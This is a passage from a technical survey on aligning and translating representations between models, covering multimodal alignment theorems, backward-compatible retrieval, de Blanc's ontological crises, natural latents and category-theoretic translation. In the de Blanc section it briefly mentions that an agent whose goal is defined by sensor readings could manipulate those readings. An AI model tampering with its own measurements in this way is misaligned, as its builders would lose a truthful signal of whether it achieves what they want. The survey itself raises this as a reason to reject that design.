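Limited room is central to a result by Thoreau, Levillain and Derksen (2025), in *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* They consider a forest observed by radar, which helps to predict canopy height, and by an optical sensor, which helps to predict chlorophyll. All the encoders and maps are linear. The optical system first learns its own task, and the radar system then minimises

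‖X₁V₁W₁ − Y₁‖² + λ‖X₁V₁Q − X₂V₂‖².

X₁ and X₂ are the radar and optical data, and Y₁ contains the quantities that the radar system should predict. The encoders V₁ and V₂ compress each sensor's data into a code of K numbers. W₁ predicts Y₁ from the radar code, Q translates the radar code into the optical one, and λ is the weight on agreement.

The theorem has two assumptions besides some technical conditions. The optical data must predict the optical targets at least as well as the best K-number summary of those targets would. The optical data must also predict the radar targets less well than the best K-number summary of the radar targets would. The theorem then states that no radar code minimises both the prediction error and the alignment error, and that the code predicts the radar targets less well than the raw radar data do.

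The proof is by contradiction. The best radar code follows the K main directions of Y₁Y₁ᵀ + λZ₂Z₂ᵀ, where Z₂ is the optical code, as far as the radar data allow. If one code were best for both aims, those directions wouldn't change with λ, so they would be the main directions of both Y₁Y₁ᵀ and Z₂Z₂ᵀ. The optical data would then predict the radar targets as well as any K-number summary could, which contradicts the second assumption.

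Suppose, for example, that the radar data record canopy height and ground slope, which are unrelated and each have variance 1. The radar task needs only height, and the optical code contains only slope. If the radar code is a single number, keeping height gives an average loss of λ and keeping slope gives an average loss of 1. The code therefore holds height when λ is below 1. When λ is above 1, it holds slope and loses height completely.

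A code of two numbers could hold both, and the conflict would disappear. The theorem's stated conditions allow this. If K equals the number of radar measurements, an invertible encoder keeps all of them, and Q can ignore whatever the optical code lacks. Agreement then doesn't hurt the radar task at any λ. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the best-aligned radar code spans the same directions as the optical code. The result is therefore a sound warning only about codes too small to hold both kinds of content.

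Thoreau and colleagues also trained nonlinear encoders on two views of artificial pictures. Both views showed the same shape, but only one contained information about texture and only the other about colour. Each encoder had to predict the shape and the feature found only in its own view. Closer alignment went with worse predictions on the training data, although small values of λ made no significant difference.

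On real forest data, alignment did not change how accurately the system identified tree species in the training set. The optical data alone gave about 20 percent higher accuracy than radar alone, and the researchers suspect that radar provided no useful additional information. They acknowledge that they didn't test performance on new data, and that their squared-error alignment differs from the commonly used contrastive losses.

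### Different sensors and different networks

*Robust Multispectral Semantic Segmentation under Missing or Full Modalities* (2026) gives a bound that doesn't require linear encoders. If several sensors must produce exactly the same code, that code can't contain more information about the target than the least informative sensor does. For example, if a camera provides 3 bits about land use and a radar provides 1 bit, the common code can contain at most 1 bit about land use. Exact agreement therefore raises the lowest achievable classification loss by at least 2 bits.

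For two language models that process the same text, this bound is zero, because neither input is more informative. Each model could in principle learn to extract whatever the other does, so training can produce agreement either by adding p to B or by removing it from A. The outcome depends on the codes' capacity and what else the loss rewards. The forest result therefore applies more directly to systems with different inputs than to systems that differ only in their training.

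Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations also have identical inputs. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes mutual feature regularisation, which trains two of them in parallel and encourages them to learn similar features. Its synthetic test data contain 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with 36 active at a time. Neither autoencoder has inputs of its own whose content could be lost, so the regularisation term mainly discourages differences that arise by chance during training.

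In *To Align or Not to Align*, Fang, Zhang and Chan (2025) trained two encoders to predict the same label from different artificial data, while a contrastive loss pulled their codes together. They varied the weight of this loss, λ, to control how strongly it enforced agreement. They also fixed the number of features that determined the label and varied how many of these both encoders received.

| Label features available to both encoders | Effect of raising λ from 0 to 2 |
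|---|---|
| 0 or 2 | Accuracy fell steadily |
| 4 | Accuracy rose until λ was about 0.4 to 0.6, then fell |
| 6 or 8 | Accuracy rose, then levelled off |

Similarity scores such as CKA rose in every case, so they gave no warning when agreement began to do harm.

Results on real data were less clear. With digits as images and sounds, the image encoder had most of the private information, and its accuracy fell slightly before partly recovering at high λ, while the audio encoder improved slightly. In sarcasm detection from video and sound, where each source had little private information, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.62 for video and from 0.58 to 0.66 for sound. Enforced agreement can therefore help a system learn its own task when the other system's code directs it towards useful features.

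### The case for removing private content

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, regard private content as an obstacle. They call the content that two inputs share the "essence" and everything else "nuisances". In their view, an ideal code keeps all of the essence and nothing else. Two photographs of dogs can have the same caption even though the dogs are different colours, so an image code that records colour can't fully match the caption's code.

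Contrastive training alone can leave much of this private content in place. In one set of experiments, researchers trained an image encoder together with an encoder for lists of the image's properties, but left one property off the lists. A linear classifier could still recover 77 percent of the missing information from the image code for shape in one dataset and 54 to 69 percent for object colour in two others, but no more than about 16 percent for location. Deeper image encoders generally removed more of the missing information.

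Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) prove in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that with unlimited data and unrestricted encoders, the contrastive loss is lowest when paired codes are identical. In practice, the codes for pictures and text collapse into different subspaces, which prevents an exact match and may leave room for private content.

To remove the nuisances, Almudévar and colleagues add β times the average squared distance between paired codes, the same quantity that came to 2c² in the calculation above. They tested this on a system that writes captions and matches pictures with captions. CIDEr measures how closely generated captions resemble human ones, and the last two columns give the percentage of searches that ranked the correct match first.

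| β | Caption quality (CIDEr) | Finding a caption for a picture | Finding a picture for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 64.2 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 92.3 | 64.0 | 52.3 |
| 0.03 | 92.6 | 63.9 | 52.1 |
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 63.0 | 50.4 |
| 0.3 | 90.5 | 59.6 | 47.1 |

A moderate penalty slightly improved the captions but worsened retrieval. Matching pictures with captions depends on what the two share, so the penalty probably removed some shared content as well. The experiments with property lists support this, since a higher β removed both shared and private information. When training could also adjust the temperature, a number that divides the similarities in the contrastive loss, the temperature fell and more of the private content remained.

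The argument for removing private content depends on which tasks matter. Almudévar and colleagues assume that nobody needs to solve a task that depends on what only one system records. This assumption is reasonable for captioning, because a system can't learn to describe details missing from its training captions. It fails in Fang and colleagues' experiments when the label depends on private features.

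### Giving private content its own place

A designer can keep the agreement loss and add a term that protects private content. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) trains an adapter to match photographs with depth maps and other versions of the same scene. An anchoring loss keeps the adapter's output close to what the original frozen network would have produced. In the earlier calculation, anchoring both systems with weight μ gives a total loss of

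2c² + 2μ(1 − c)²,

which is lowest at c = μ/(1 + μ). Equal weights cut the private factors to half strength, and an anchor nine times as strong keeps them at 90 percent. Agreement still weakens the private factors but no longer eliminates them.

*HRIL* (2026) instead adds a term that encourages every coordinate to vary. This prevents coordinates from collapsing to a constant, but it doesn't guarantee that private content survives, because the variation could come from shared content.

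Another solution is to split each code into a shared part and a private part, and to enforce agreement only on the shared part. *InfoMAE* (Kimura, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for sensors that record signals such as sound and vibration. It defines the shared part U as the most compact code that contains everything both sensors can compute. The private part V is the most compact code that, together with U, can rebuild that sensor's data. In the example above, U would be s, and the private parts would be p and q.

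Real data can rarely be split exactly, so Kimura and colleagues train an approximation. One loss pulls the two estimates of U together, a reconstruction loss makes the codes retain enough information for decoding, and another loss discourages V from repeating U. They report improvements of over 60 percent on tasks that combine sensors and 22 percent on average on tasks with one sensor. These figures don't isolate the benefit of a private part, because the method also trains each encoder on plentiful unpaired data before aligning the encoders.

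*Robust Multispectral Semantic Segmentation under Missing or Full Modalities* builds the split into the network's architecture and sends each sensor's private part to the decoder depending on whether that sensor is available. A formal split may not always be necessary if the representation has enough room. In the synthetic test by Dhimoila and colleagues, translation training left nearly all the private factors intact when the dictionaries were large enough to represent every factor.

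### Making a new model match an old one

Companies that run search engines face this trade-off when they replace an embedding model. The old model encoded a gallery of stored items as vectors that can't be compared with the new model's queries. *VIBRA* (Yang, Liu and Zhao, 2026) reports that re-encoding the gallery, known as backfilling, takes hundreds of GPU hours for billions of items. Backfilling is impossible if the original items are gone.

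Shen and colleagues introduced backward-compatible training in 2020 to avoid this. They train the new model so that the old model's frozen classifier also works on the new model's vectors, which pulls each new vector towards the old position of its class. Ideally, a query encoded by the new model should be at least as close to stored items of the same class as it was when encoded by the old model, and at least as far from items of other classes. Checking every pair is impractical, so researchers usually test whether searches of the old stored vectors are more accurate when the new model encodes the queries.

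Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, note that a model trained under this constraint often performs worse than one trained independently. One remedy adds dimensions at every update, so that the original dimensions stay compatible while the new ones can hold new information. This again splits the representation into shared and private parts, and the model grows more complex with each update. Another remedy fixes the position of every class in advance, but everyone who trains a model must then agree on those positions.

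Ricci and colleagues propose using a classifier's existing class scores or probabilities as its code. Two classifiers with the same list of classes then have matching coordinates without compatibility training, and a fixed linear correction handles new classes. The code has one number per class, although keeping only the largest values saves storage. It can omit differences between items when those differences don't affect the class scores, so it is better suited to finding items of the right class than to finding one particular item.

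A map can match the new model's representations to the old model's without changing the new model. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning*, freeze both models and fit a rotation from the new space to the old one. They also fit a more flexible map that updates the stored vectors without reprocessing the images. The table gives the percentage of searches whose top result belonged to the right class. In the first upgrade, the old model had trained on 500 of the 1,000 classes. In the second, both models had trained on all 1,000, but the new one had a more powerful architecture.

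| Query | Gallery | More classes | Better architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | 43.6 | 55.6 |
| New model, no map | Old model | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| New model, rotated | Old model | 43.9 | 65.5 |
| New model, rotated | Old vectors, updated by a map | 57.4 | 73.5 |
| New model, rotated | New model, rotated | 61.6 | 76.6 |

The accuracy in the last row equals the new model's accuracy without any map, because a rotation preserves distances. When the old gallery was left unchanged, the first upgrade gained only 0.4 of a possible 18 points, and the second gained 9.9 of 21. In the first upgrade, the old vectors probably don't separate the 500 unfamiliar classes well, and a better query can't restore distinctions the old vectors lack. Re-encoding less than half of the gallery, starting with the items furthest from their class averages, was enough to reach the new model's full accuracy.

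Ricci and colleagues also tried a map that could depart from a rotation by a limited amount. On photographs of bird species, it raised the new model's accuracy on its own gallery from 71.8 to 75.4 percent. The training used species labels, so the improvement may come from adapting to the bird photographs rather than from matching the old model.

Yang and colleagues point out a more basic limit to fitting a new query to the old one. A perfect fit would return exactly the same results as the old query, including every mistake. They therefore train the new image or text encoder to find relevant items in the old gallery rather than to copy the old query. The training target is a weighted average of queries from the new model, the old model and a third model, all expressed in the old model's space.

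Averaging the models' scores helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose one model scores the right caption 1 point below wrong caption X and 4 points above wrong caption Y, while another scores it 3 points above X and 1 point below Y. Each model ranks a wrong caption first, but when their scores are averaged, the right one beats X by 1 point and Y by 1.5. If both models scored the right caption below X, no weighted average could correct the error.

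In 50 tests on image and caption search, the resulting encoder put the right item first more often than the old model, by an average of 6.5 percentage points and by up to 18. It also beat an existing method that runs both the old and new encoders for every query, by an average of 2.3 points. Some of the improvement may come from the third model, which the new encoder learns from during training.

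## When is a faithful translation guaranteed to exist?

Researchers fitted the translations described so far and then measured their quality, but theory can sometimes settle in advance whether a faithful translation exists. An early attempt, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011), considers an agent whose goals are given by a utility function, which assigns each state in the agent's model of the world a number for how desirable it is. If the agent adopts a better model, the function no longer applies, because the new model has different states. For example, a programmer might define a temperature goal in terms of moving atoms, but a quantum model may contain no distinct atoms.

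Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid the problem, since the possible sequences of readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because readings are only a proxy for what the agent's builders want, and the agent could manipulate them.

### Restating a goal in a new model

De Blanc's solution is a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states under that distribution. Using one language model's probe on a second model likewise requires a map from the second to the first.

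The map φ must depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that relabelling the states of one gives the other, φ must be such a relabelling. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ must be nearly a relabelling. These requirements allow several equally good maps when a model has interchangeable states, like the corners of the square in an earlier section.

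De Blanc works this out for models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes with some probability, and the new state determines the probabilities of the sensor readings. Let Tˣ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action x and R the matrix of reading probabilities, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. A second map ψ goes from old states to new ones. Each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict action x in the new model, φ translates the current state into the old model, T₀ˣ predicts what happens there, and ψ translates the result back. De Blanc chooses the two maps that minimise

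Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(R₁ ‖ R₀φ) + D(R₀ ‖ R₁ψ).

D compares two matrices column by column and adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). This divergence is zero when p and q are equal, and it grows as q gives less probability to things that p expects. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor in the last two terms, which the sizes of the matrices rule out. This version follows the description in its text.)

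In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc searched for a map between the old and new models from ten random starting points, and the table shows the best one found. The fourth column adds a different goal for comparison, and the last shows how often a cell in the new model returns to itself after translation to the old model and back.

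| New cell | Old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell | Returns to itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 72% |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 | 28% |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 72% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The agent keeps its goal of reaching the right end, because both models have a right end that it can recognise. The new model's middle cell has no counterpart in the old model, so the map splits it between two old cells. De Blanc describes both round trips as close to perfect, but the middle cell usually comes back as one of its neighbours. If the goal had been to reach the third cell in the old model, the agent would now prefer the fourth cell in the new one and count the middle cell as half a success.

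A best-fit map therefore gives an answer whether or not an exact counterpart exists. The remaining divergence shows that the models differ, but it is a total over all states and actions, so a bad match for the one state that matters can be hard to notice. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

### The natural latents theorem

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a counterpart must exist. Two agents, A and B, observe the same data, which consist of two parts, X₁ and X₂. They make identical predictions about the data, but each explains them with its own latent variable (Λ_A for A, Λ_B for B), which appears in the agent's model but not in the data. The paper's theorem gives the conditions under which A can be sure that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever latent B uses.

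Both latents must satisfy mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent is known, so the latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Λ_A must also satisfy redundancy, meaning that either part of the data alone determines it, so Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be determined from any sizeable region, and the detailed states of distant regions are independent once it is known.

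In the exact case, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent given any fixed value of Λ_B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, they are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Λ_B therefore allows only one value of Λ_A.

Redundancy is also necessary. B could use X₁ itself as its latent, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. Λ_A must then be a function of X₁. B could also use X₂, so Λ_A must be a function of X₂ too.

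The car sensors from an earlier section show what the theorem covers. Suppose X₁ comes from a camera that records shape and colour, X₂ comes from a scanner that records shape and distance, and the three properties are unrelated. Shape is a natural latent. If Λ_A is shape, A can recover it from any latent B might use. If Λ_A is shape and colour, it still makes the two parts independent, but B might use shape and distance, which doesn't contain the colour. The guarantee therefore covers only content that both parts of the data share. It also doesn't guarantee that Λ_B can be recovered from Λ_A, since Λ_B may contain much that Λ_A lacks. If Λ_B is a natural latent too, each determines the other.

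Real latents satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error ε_med is the information that X₁ still gives about X₂ when Λ_B is known. The redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainty about Λ_A that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂. The uncertainty about Λ_A for someone who knows Λ_B is then at most

ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

When the two redundancy errors share one limit, ε_red, this becomes Wentworth and Lorell's ε_med + 2ε_red. Three steps establish the bound:

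1. Someone who knows Λ_B and then also learns X₁ has at most ε₁ of uncertainty left about Λ_A. The starting uncertainty is therefore at most ε₁ plus whatever X₁ reveals about Λ_A.
2. X₁ can't reveal more about Λ_A alone than about Λ_A and X₂ together.
3. X₁ reveals at most ε_med about X₂. Once X₂ is known too, at most ε₂ remains to be revealed about Λ_A.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The first 1,000 flips are X₁ and the next 1,000 are X₂. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

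Let Λ_A be whichever side came up more often in the first batch. That batch determines it exactly, so ε₁ is 0. The second batch nearly determines it. With a bias of 0.7, for example, both batches are practically certain to contain more heads than tails. The second batch leaves much doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6 percent of the time. Averaged over all biases, the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits.

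Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts that error twice, so someone who knows the bias should have at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. Using the separate errors gives a tighter limit of 0.058 bits, a derivation they leave as an exercise. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, slightly below the tighter limit, so the guarantee holds.

The example illustrates the theorem, but neither of its latents is natural in the strict sense. The bias isn't redundant, because 1,000 flips give only an estimate of it. The majority side doesn't mediate, because batches with 900 and 600 heads lead to different predictions for the next batch, although heads has the majority in both. The table gives rough calculations for three latents computed from the first batch.

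| Latent | Bits it contains | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority side | 1.0 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads, sorted into ten equal ranges | 3.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Exact number of heads | 10.0 | 6.1 | 0 |

A more detailed latent captures more of what the batches share, but the second batch determines it less reliably. None of these latents makes both errors small. Larger batches would allow finer ranges, but the same trade-off would still apply.

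A looser, stochastic definition of redundancy suits the coin's bias better. It requires only that one batch add little information about the latent once the other is known. For the coin, the second batch adds about half a bit. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood writes that he and Jeremy Gillen are still trying to prove that if a latent is natural in this looser sense, then a deterministic one exists that is almost as good.

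Part of the theory behind that question has already needed a new proof. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that replacing a latent with a random draw based on only one part of the data nearly preserves redundancy, but Gillen and Harwood showed that the proof was wrong. Lorell (2025) then published a new proof in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The new proof uses a different measure of error and also covers mediation. The mistake doesn't affect the translation theorem, because the three steps above don't use resampling.

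### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that both agents make identical predictions, which no two separately trained networks do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same line of research, shows that a small difference in predictions can lead to a large difference in latents.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are random strings of a million bits each. A assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to the strings being unrelated and the remaining probability to X₂ being a copy of X₁. B swaps these two probabilities. Their predictions diverge by at most 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the length of the strings, but A's natural latent is the entire string, while B's is almost empty.

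A little shared experience would end such a disagreement. One pair of matching strings favours copying by odds of 2 to the power of a million, which easily outweighs B's initial doubt. Two systems that have learned from the same data are therefore unlikely to differ in this way about common situations, though they could differ about situations that neither has encountered.

The agents must also divide the data in the same way, because the division determines which latents exist. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips of the coin instead of batches, knowing the second flip would still leave 0.92 of a possible 1 bit of uncertainty about the first, so almost nothing about the coin would be redundant. Wentworth and Lorell assume the agents can find a common division. They also advise grouping many observations into a few large parts, because their bound gets worse as the number of parts grows.

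In a forum discussion, Adragna objects that any dataset contains a massive number of natural latents. The dogs in a collection share the latent "dog", but the three-legged grey ones share further properties, and so do the members of every other subset. The theorem doesn't determine which of these latents a system will learn. One could add the assumption that systems favour latents that hold over large parts of the world.

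Some divisions have no useful natural latent. An exact natural latent must be something that each of the two parts determines on its own, and the parts must be independent once its value is known. Suppose two sensors each report whether an object is round, and they disagree 10 percent of the time. Neither report determines the other, so the only quantity that each determines exactly is a constant, which can't explain why they usually agree. Using the first sensor's report as the latent gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, which is large because the report contains at most 1 bit of information.

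Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be common in trained systems. A system with limited capacity should favour them because they are the smallest latents that explain how the parts of the data are related. A system with unreliable inputs should favour them because they contain everything it could learn from any one part. These arguments are informal, and Wentworth and Lorell don't measure either condition in a trained network. Their evidence that concepts converge in practice is the success of human language, interpretable features in neural networks, model merging, and the study by Huh and colleagues, whose findings later work has qualified considerably.

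*An Ontology of Representations* disputes the stronger conclusion that capable systems will converge on one objective model of reality. It argues that the pressures towards convergence depend on scale and on the observer, and that current systems are learning the statistics of a human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories. This objection matters more for translation between systems with very different sensors or training data than between two current systems, which both learn from that filtered world.

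Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that a function exists. Suppose B stores the shape of the car in encrypted form. The encrypted shape still makes the camera and scanner data independent, so A's latent is a function of it, but nobody without the key could fit that function from a reasonable number of examples. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the two systems share a geometry. Two natural latents may determine each other perfectly even if similar shapes are close together in one system and far apart in the other. The rotations fitted earlier between real models are therefore a stronger finding than the theorem implies. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

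### Translating relations as well as points

Knowing how things are related can make a translation easier to find. Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such structure. A category is a collection of objects and the relations between them, called morphisms. Morphisms can be chained, so a relation from a to b and another from b to c give a relation from a to c. A functor maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and relations to relations. It must preserve chains, so translating two relations and then chaining them gives the same result as chaining them first and translating the result. A map that matches words correctly but turns "opposite of" into "part of" isn't a functor.

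Sheshmani and You (2021), in *Categorical Representation Learning*, turn this into a method of translating between datasets. They represent every object as a vector and every relation f as a matrix M_f. For example, the matrix for "antonym" should turn the vector for "bright" into the vector for "dark". They learn both the vectors and the matrices from how often things occur together. At the ideal solution, the score for a pair of objects is the same logarithm of relative co-occurrence that appears in Huh and colleagues' argument.

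A matrix V then translates one dataset's vectors into the other's. If N_f is the matrix for the corresponding relation in the second dataset, applying the relation and then translating should give the same result as translating and then applying the relation, so N_f V = V M_f. Training minimises

Σ ‖N_f V − V M_f‖²,

where the sum runs over the relations. This loss doesn't include any matched objects.

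For example, suppose both datasets have two dimensions and one relation, a quarter turn in each. Rotations in a plane give the same result in either order, so every rotation V gives a loss of zero. The relation rules out reflections but doesn't determine the angle. One matched pair of vectors then determines the map, whereas an unrestricted linear map in two dimensions needs two pairs. If both datasets also have a relation that flips the sign of the second coordinate, the only orthogonal maps left are the identity and the map that reverses every vector. Choosing between them still requires a matched pair.

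Sheshmani and You recognise that the relations may not determine the map. They attribute this to matrices that lose information by sending some directions to zero, and they add a second loss on a few known pairs. But the problem is more general, since the quarter turn loses no information and still leaves every rotation possible. Without the restriction to orthogonal maps, V = 0 would also satisfy the structure loss.

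The method also requires knowing which relation in one dataset corresponds to which in the other. If "antonym" in English were paired with "synonym" in French, minimising the loss would favour a wrong translation. Sheshmani and You claim in their abstract that their text translator outperforms existing deep learning models "by 17 times", but they present their experiments as preliminary results and a proof of concept.

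### Do brains and networks preserve the same changes?

*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) applies a similar idea to human brains and image networks. It tests whether both systems preserve changes from one picture to another, such as from a lifeless object to an animal, whereas most comparisons match the systems' responses to each picture or the distances between pictures. If both preserve a change, applying it to the brain's response and then translating the result to the network should agree with translating first and then applying the change in the network.

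Nobody can apply such a change directly to a brain's response, so Kamitani defines it in a third space, the vectors of another model. For two pictures, Δ is the difference between their vectors in that space. One linear map, Φ_B, predicts the corresponding change in brain activity, and another, Φ_M, predicts the change in the network. A third map, η, translates brain activity into network activations. The test is whether

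η(Φ_B(Δ)) = Φ_M(Δ).

This is the path consistency described earlier, with the brain as the intermediate space between the third space and the network. Kamitani fits the maps separately, so the routes need not agree, and he says the maps aren't strict functors.

The score is the average mismatch divided by the mismatch when the pairing of changes is shuffled, averaged over both directions of translation. A score of 0 is perfect, and Kamitani treats 1 as chance. He first tested it on artificial data with five factors. One network kept only an object's position, and another kept only its size, angle and colour. A standard correlation measure gave both networks 0.99. On his score, the position network got 0.02 for changes in position and about 0.57 for the others, and the second network showed the reverse. The test can show which changes are preserved, which a single overall similarity score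 can't.

The main experiment used three image networks, brain scans of five people looking at photographs, and three models (CLIP's text encoder, DINOv2 and DreamSim) that supplied the third space. The maps were fitted on 1,200 photographs and tested on the 2,450 ordered pairs that can be formed from 50 others. The table gives scores averaged over brain areas and network layers.

| Change in | All three spaces | DreamSim only |
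|---|---|---|
| Animacy (living or not) | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Texture | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Fineness of detail | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Brightness | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Curvature | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Real-world size | 0.72 | 0.59 |

Kamitani emphasises that animacy scored best, but its lead over texture depends largely on the choice of third space. He checked whether each space represents each property at all. DINOv2 failed on four of the six properties and CLIP on two. He marks these failures but keeps them in the averages. In DreamSim, which passed on all six, animacy is barely ahead of texture. The pattern across brain areas and layers seems more secure. Changes in brightness and detail matched best between early visual areas and shallow layers, and changes in animacy and size matched best between higher visual areas and deep layers. Kamitani settled the analysis on one person's data and confirmed this pattern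 in the other four people.

A score below 1 is weaker evidence than it appears, because a network with no relation to the data scored 0.57 in the artificial test. One likely reason is that Kamitani shuffles the changes after fitting the maps. If Φ_M and η have both fitted the same accidental patterns in the network's activations, their predictions agree even though nothing is shared. Shuffling the network's responses and then refitting the maps would give a better chance level. The 0.57 doesn't carry over directly to brain data, but it makes the scores between 0.5 and 0.7 hard to interpret.

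### What the formalism leaves open

In *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning*, Crescenzi (2024) surveys the wider case for category theory. He argues that deep learning relies on design choices that researchers can rarely justify in advance, and that a common language for how systems combine could give the field more structure. He also argues that learning functors instead of isolated maps can improve results because it preserves structure.

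Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, objects that category theory provides "a language for relating structures rather than prescribing the structures themselves". Similarity, uncertainty, learning and the connection to the outside world all require further assumptions. Both applications above support this objection. Sheshmani and You had to learn the relations from co-occurrence and add known pairs, and Kamitani had to choose a third space, a choice that changed the results. The equation N_f V = V M_f can be used to test a proposed translation, but it doesn't specify which relations to preserve.

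Shani also tested how well several mathematical approaches reproduce the categories people sort items into. The approach based on category theory grouped items only by their connections in a knowledge graph. It matched the human categories for 25 percent of items, compared with 61 percent for grouping by distance between vectors. Shani warns against treating the scores as a ranking, because the methods used different data and each is only one way of applying its theory. Still, the result counts against Sheshmani and You's slogan, "Morphism is all you need", at least when the available relations are as sparse as those in a knowledge graph.
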